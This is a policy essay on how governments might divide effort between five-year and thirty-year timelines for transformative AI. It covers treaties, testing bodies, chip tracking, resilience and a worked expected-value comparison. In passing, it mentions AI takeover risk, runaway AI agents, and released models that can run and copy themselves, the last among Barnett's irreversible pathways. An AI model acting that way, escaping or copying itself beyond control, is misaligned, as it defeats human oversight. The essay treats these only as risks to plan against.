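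The argument for making a strict AI treaty early is that it may be impossible later. Once dozens of countries can train a frontier model, one country's refusal would undermine a cap. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 supports this argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty benefited from American and Soviet promises to protect their allies, but also from being made when only five countries had tested a bomb. A strict AI treaty would also give governments a reason to build verification tools, which nobody will pay for without one.

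A strict treaty would fare worse over thirty years in other ways. It would lock in a measure that is likely to go out of date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar clause before any great power signed it. American presidents would have to uphold it through eight elections, while the benefits people were giving up became more obvious each year.

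If transformative AI is five years away, only a strict agreement between the United States and China would change much, and it would have to rely on inspecting known data centres because better chips would not be ready. Such an agreement is unlikely, since the two governments have so far agreed only to talk. If transformative AI is thirty years away, a convention with light duties and a strong procedure for tightening them looks better. A chip register and hardware research would be worth starting in either case, since they would make strict limits possible later.

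### How international AI agreements do on the five tests

The Council of Europe's convention applies when AI affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and that trigger should make as much sense in 2056 as it does now. A compute cap has the weakest trigger of the arrangements here. The September call for states to meet when models cross capability thresholds would age better, but someone would have to run the tests. The network of national institutes is the obvious candidate, but its members would need the right to examine one another's leading models.

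These arrangements are weakest when they need updating. An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so each new member adds another possible veto. The Paris Call isn't binding, so its signatories can rewrite it at any time. The ozone or shipping procedure is easiest to adopt while a treaty is being drafted, before there are parties who would have to consent to it. The voting rules in Guterres's framework therefore matter more than its first list of duties.

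Some of these bodies are more independent than others. The UN Panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, so they are better protected than officials on a national delegation. The institutes' network is only as independent as its members, and the American institute has already had its reports restricted. Companies help write the Paris Call promises that they would have to keep.

A ratified treaty has a secure legal basis, though a party can usually leave by giving notice. The UN's AI bodies depend on a General Assembly resolution and on a budget that many members pay late. Its AI panel could still last a long time, as the UN's climate science panel has kept working through political conflict since 1988. But the climate panel's full assessments take six or seven years each, and an AI panel on that schedule would describe models that nobody uses any more.

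The US–China incident channel could be useful soonest. It needs no ratification or new hardware, and it could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It still existed in 2024, but the Kremlin said that year that the two presidents were not using it. Officials could keep an AI channel from falling out of use by using it for small incidents as well as large ones.

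## How should effort be divided between the five-year and the thirty-year case?

Governments should first fund work that is useful whenever transformative AI arrives, such as training testers, collecting incident reports and keeping records of AI chips. Based on the evidence as of late 2026, they could reasonably split the rest of their effort about evenly between quick rules and institutions that take years to build. Informed people disagree about this split, mainly because they disagree about when a given effort would do the most good and whether governments that wait will still be able to act.

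### Probability and leverage

In his Forethought essay, Ord warns policymakers against planning for whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until events are under way. He favours spreading work across the possible dates. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be overdoing this.

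Ord would like to see more slow projects, such as founding research fields and training students, and less reliance on the details of today's companies and governments. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. If transformative AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. The same calculation applies to a testing body that needs five years to become competent, but if the chance were 1 in 2, it would keep only half. Ord also concedes that work on AI risk is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours acting soon.

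Other researchers at Forethought separate the probability of a date from its leverage, the difference that a given effort would make if that date turned out to be right. Many people think early arrival offers more leverage, because fewer people would have worked on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), two researchers reply that this leaves out half of the calculation:

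benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

Two researchers estimated the value of the future if AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of judgement. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got much lower figures but also put 2035 highest. On their numbers, someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by about 30% to 50% more in that case than in the 2035 case. They think experienced researchers and officials who can start immediately probably meet this condition, but funders probably don't, because large sums take time to spend well. For work on improving the world that follows, rather than preventing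 a takeover, they favour dates ten or more years away.

The numbers are fragile. The first researcher's factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. That year scores low largely because both researchers expect China to have more influence by then and think that would make the future worse. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their distinction between people and money is more useful. A government has both, so it could assign its present experts to urgent work and commit long-term budgets to slower projects.

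In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper doubts that any single date will be decisive. He wants more government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation instead of a race to solve one technical problem. A commenter replied that the decisive period will last a few decades at most. Even if the commenter is right, institutions would have to work throughout that period.

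### Measures for any date

In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) listed four "no regret" measures: independent testing of models, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. He thought these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He also considered security strict enough to make researchers' work unpleasant, compulsory outside testing before release, and dramatic public demonstrations of misuse, but feared that these steps would slow progress and provoke a backlash if powerful AI came later.

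The question is more pressing now that Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Some mistakes would also be harder to reverse than others, since a company can relax excessive security but can't recover a stolen model.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. Their argument has four premises:

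- Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing, better pay and faster hiring for experts, and security standards. They expect these measures to place little burden on companies. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

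SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the danger of writing details into law too early. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. A regulator could have changed the $100 million threshold much faster than the legislature.

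Winter and Bullock's ten-year premise makes their plan less secure over thirty years. They accept that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI was clearly not near. A finance ministry would probably agree and cut the staff, who would then be missing when progress resumed. Testing teams would be more likely to last if they also did everyday work that other departments valued.

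### Powers that expire

Building capacity now and deciding later works only if governments can still act when they decide. Barnett describes 15 ways they could lose the power to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they can't track new production | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips |
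| Limits on training | Training methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less training, or models gain ability by running longer | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run and copy itself | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between countries changes | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; states don't punish violations |

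Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that could substantially help develop a directly harmful one. AI already does much of the research at Anthropic, so someone who expects that research to lead to a dangerous system could argue that the world has already taken one of the irreversible steps.

The pathways also worsen one another. For example, untracked chips matter more once better methods let a few of them train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained. The advice is therefore to act early. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and limit the spread of chipmaking equipment. The United States and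 China could begin exchanging information about their data centres.

These steps would preserve only part of the power to restrain AI, because they deal with hardware while training methods would keep improving. Barnett expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Preserving the full power for thirty years would therefore mean using much of it from the start. A government unwilling to do that should expect a cap on training compute to become harder to enforce each year. Barnett's ratings are judgements, but the one for training methods is consistent with the steady fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability.

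### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the same trend. If control over AI weakens as training gets cheaper, a defence that depends on control could fail all at once, so they would rather make society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it, which they call resilience.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts resilience policies into four kinds. Three should help whatever AI becomes: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and preparing specific defences such as early warning systems. The fourth includes releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. The paper admits that this fourth kind could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommends it cautiously, with a readiness to change course.

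In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to powerful models works for a few months at most, because open models soon catch up. Enforcing restrictions for longer would mean licensing releases and limiting open models. They prefer to strengthen the likely targets of attacks. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers' requests. That screening would stop some attackers whether or not they had used AI.

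A delay of a few months may be worth more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow, though they accept that restrictions might help in the short run. With METR's measure of what AI can do doubling every 3.6 months, a short delay could give software makers time to repair serious flaws before attackers get the same tools. Equipping thousands of hospitals and schools would take much longer, so resilience would only partly protect them by 2031. By 2056, resilience could be one of the best investments a government had made. But it needs legislators and many agencies to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan think American government has become bad at that. It also does little about an AI takeover, a risk they consider speculative.

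Barnett, Winter and Bullock, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about how far governments should restrict AI, but all recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more expertise or information inside government. Those measures are worth funding now, even though people still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

### A worked sum

Governments then have to choose between measures that suit different dates. Suppose that a quick rule, A, is worth 10 if transformative AI arrives within five years and 1 if it arrives later. A slow-built body, B, is worth 1 if transformative AI arrives within five years and 6 if it arrives later. If p is the chance of early arrival,

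A = 10p + (1 − p)

B = p + 6(1 − p).

At Ord's 20%, A scores 2.8 and B scores 5.0. They tie when p is 5/14, or about 36%. At 50%, A leads by 5.5 to 3.5.

These values are invented, but the sum shows how much the answer depends on things other than the forecast.

| Change to the assumptions | A at 20% | B at 20% | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| A hardens and does harm later, so it is worth −2 instead of 1 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 47% |
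| A loses half its early value before transformative AI arrives | 1.8 | 5.0 | 56% |
| B has a one-in-three chance of surviving until it is needed | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10% |

OSHA's chemical limits show that a hurried rule can become difficult to change, and compute thresholds show that one can lose value within a few years. The one-in-three figure is the estimate for a new American agency with a statute. It is probably too pessimistic here, because a successor often takes over a closed agency's work. Still, the chance of survival affects the result more than anything else in the table. If legislators gave B a statute, or gave a regulator the power to rewrite A, that might improve the outcome as much as a better forecast would.

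The sum also gives a project the same value whether transformative AI arrives in 2034 or 2056. At a 35% chance of arrival within five years, A and B nearly tie, at 4.15 and 4.25. But suppose the remaining 65% is split into a 45% chance of arrival between then and 2050, when B is only half built and worth 3, and a 20% chance of arrival after 2050. B's score then falls to 2.9, so slow projects need to become useful before they are finished.

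An incident-reporting rule and a testing body can also help each other. The rule would give the testers records to learn from, and the testers could tell legislators when a number in the rule no longer made sense. Building both could therefore be worth more than the sum of their separate scores.

The budget should be split between the two measures even if one scores higher, because the first ten people in an office usually achieve more than the next ten. If four times the money brings twice the benefit, the best budget shares are proportional to the squares of the scores. Measure A would get about 24% of the money at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, 49% at a 35% chance, and 71% at a 50% chance. Ord's forecast predates November's evidence of faster AI research. If that evidence raises the chance to about 35%, the two measures should get nearly equal shares.

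Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but forecasters of AI risk have neither kind of evidence. They recommend policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. That is a good reason to start with incident reporting and expert staff, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between A and B, since each is worth little in one of the two cases. A government that funds only B is acting as if early arrival were unlikely, even if it never names a probability.

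### The cost in money and liberty

Keeping options open is cheap compared with most government programmes. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney estimates that an American testing centre able to carry out the Trump administration's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year. That is more than eight times CAISI's present budget, but running the centre for thirty years would cost about $2.5 billion before inflation.

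Winter and Bullock go much further and call for "almost unlimited" spending. They argue that a measure is justified even if it has only a 5% chance of helping with something as important as transformative AI. But that reasoning would justify almost any project, so it can't help an official choose between them. Skilled people are also scarcer than money, and a large budget spent in a hurry could draw them into the wrong work.

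The more serious concern is the loss of liberty. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that officials with new regulatory tools will look for excuses to use them. They answer that testing and reporting are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic. They think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in contract talks.

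Supervision is a weaker safeguard over thirty years, because a power that one government builds carefully will pass to others. Before creating a power, legislators should ask what the least trustworthy government they can imagine would do with it. Testing staff would pose little danger. But if a chip stopped working whenever it failed to report its location, as Barnett suggests, officials could use the system to shut down a critic's computers as well as an illegal training run, so it would need independent control. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

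### Warnings that do not come true

Clark worries that dramatising a danger that never appears will make people less willing to listen next time, and that describing a misuse could give someone the idea. Ord has a similar concern about naming a year, because most people hear it as a deadline, after which they can complain that nothing happened. Even if Kokotajlo's forecast was sound, anyone who repeated only its peak year would have had a 73% chance of seeing that year pass without the event.

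Recent AI progress has exceeded most forecasts, which for now reduces the danger that people will stop taking warnings seriously. That danger will grow if the 2030s pass without a transformation. By 2040, people may remember the warnings of 2026 as a false alarm, even though the chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2050 was between a tenth and a third.

An institution can survive even if the warning that produced it doesn't come true. The NIH's committee on recombinant DNA outlived the fears that led to it. It helped that scientists who had raised the alarm were willing to say it had been too strong. In case their own warnings prove too strong, supporters of AI rules could publish ranges of dates for transformative AI and state what evidence would make them relax a rule.

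They could also justify each institution by what it does today. A body that tests software for security flaws and helps agencies buy AI has work to do even if every forecast is wrong. Watney adds that when an idea is too closely identified with one party, the other is tempted to oppose it and later dismantle it. This fits the record of American agencies, which are more likely to be abolished when control of government changes hands.

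### Who sets the terms while governments wait?

Watney expects major AI laws to come in bursts after shocks. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States had created NASA and DARPA, its military research agency, and passed a large education act. If nobody has good proposals ready after an AI shock, legislators may turn to whatever industry has written. Companies have the staff to prepare proposals in advance, and few public bodies do.

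Waiting also lets companies grow stronger and customers grow more dependent on them, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. Barnett rates company influence as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. The 2026 elections support the first rating, because heavy spending by AI super PACs provoked a backlash. But nobody has restored the higher fines in the original version of New York's RAISE Act.

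Winter and Bullock agree that companies can't be left to govern themselves. Private companies serve their shareholders, and a group of careful ones can't force a reckless rival to follow a voluntary standard. But government capacity alone won't solve this. Britain has skilled testers, yet they can examine closed models only if the companies agree. The longer governments wait to claim a right of access, the more companies can treat access as a favour and attach conditions to it.

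Governments have more reason to delay precise limits than basic duties. They could require the largest developers to report incidents and admit inspectors now, while leaving compute limits and safety thresholds open until testers know more. Officials would then at least know where to look for problems if transformative AI came by 2031, and would have decades of records to use in setting the limits if it came in 2056.

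They should also avoid closing off other governments' options. In 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes few laws and probably would not have reversed it or filled the gap soon. If the ban had survived, it would have blocked California's and New York's reporting duties until 2035, after the five-year period had ended.
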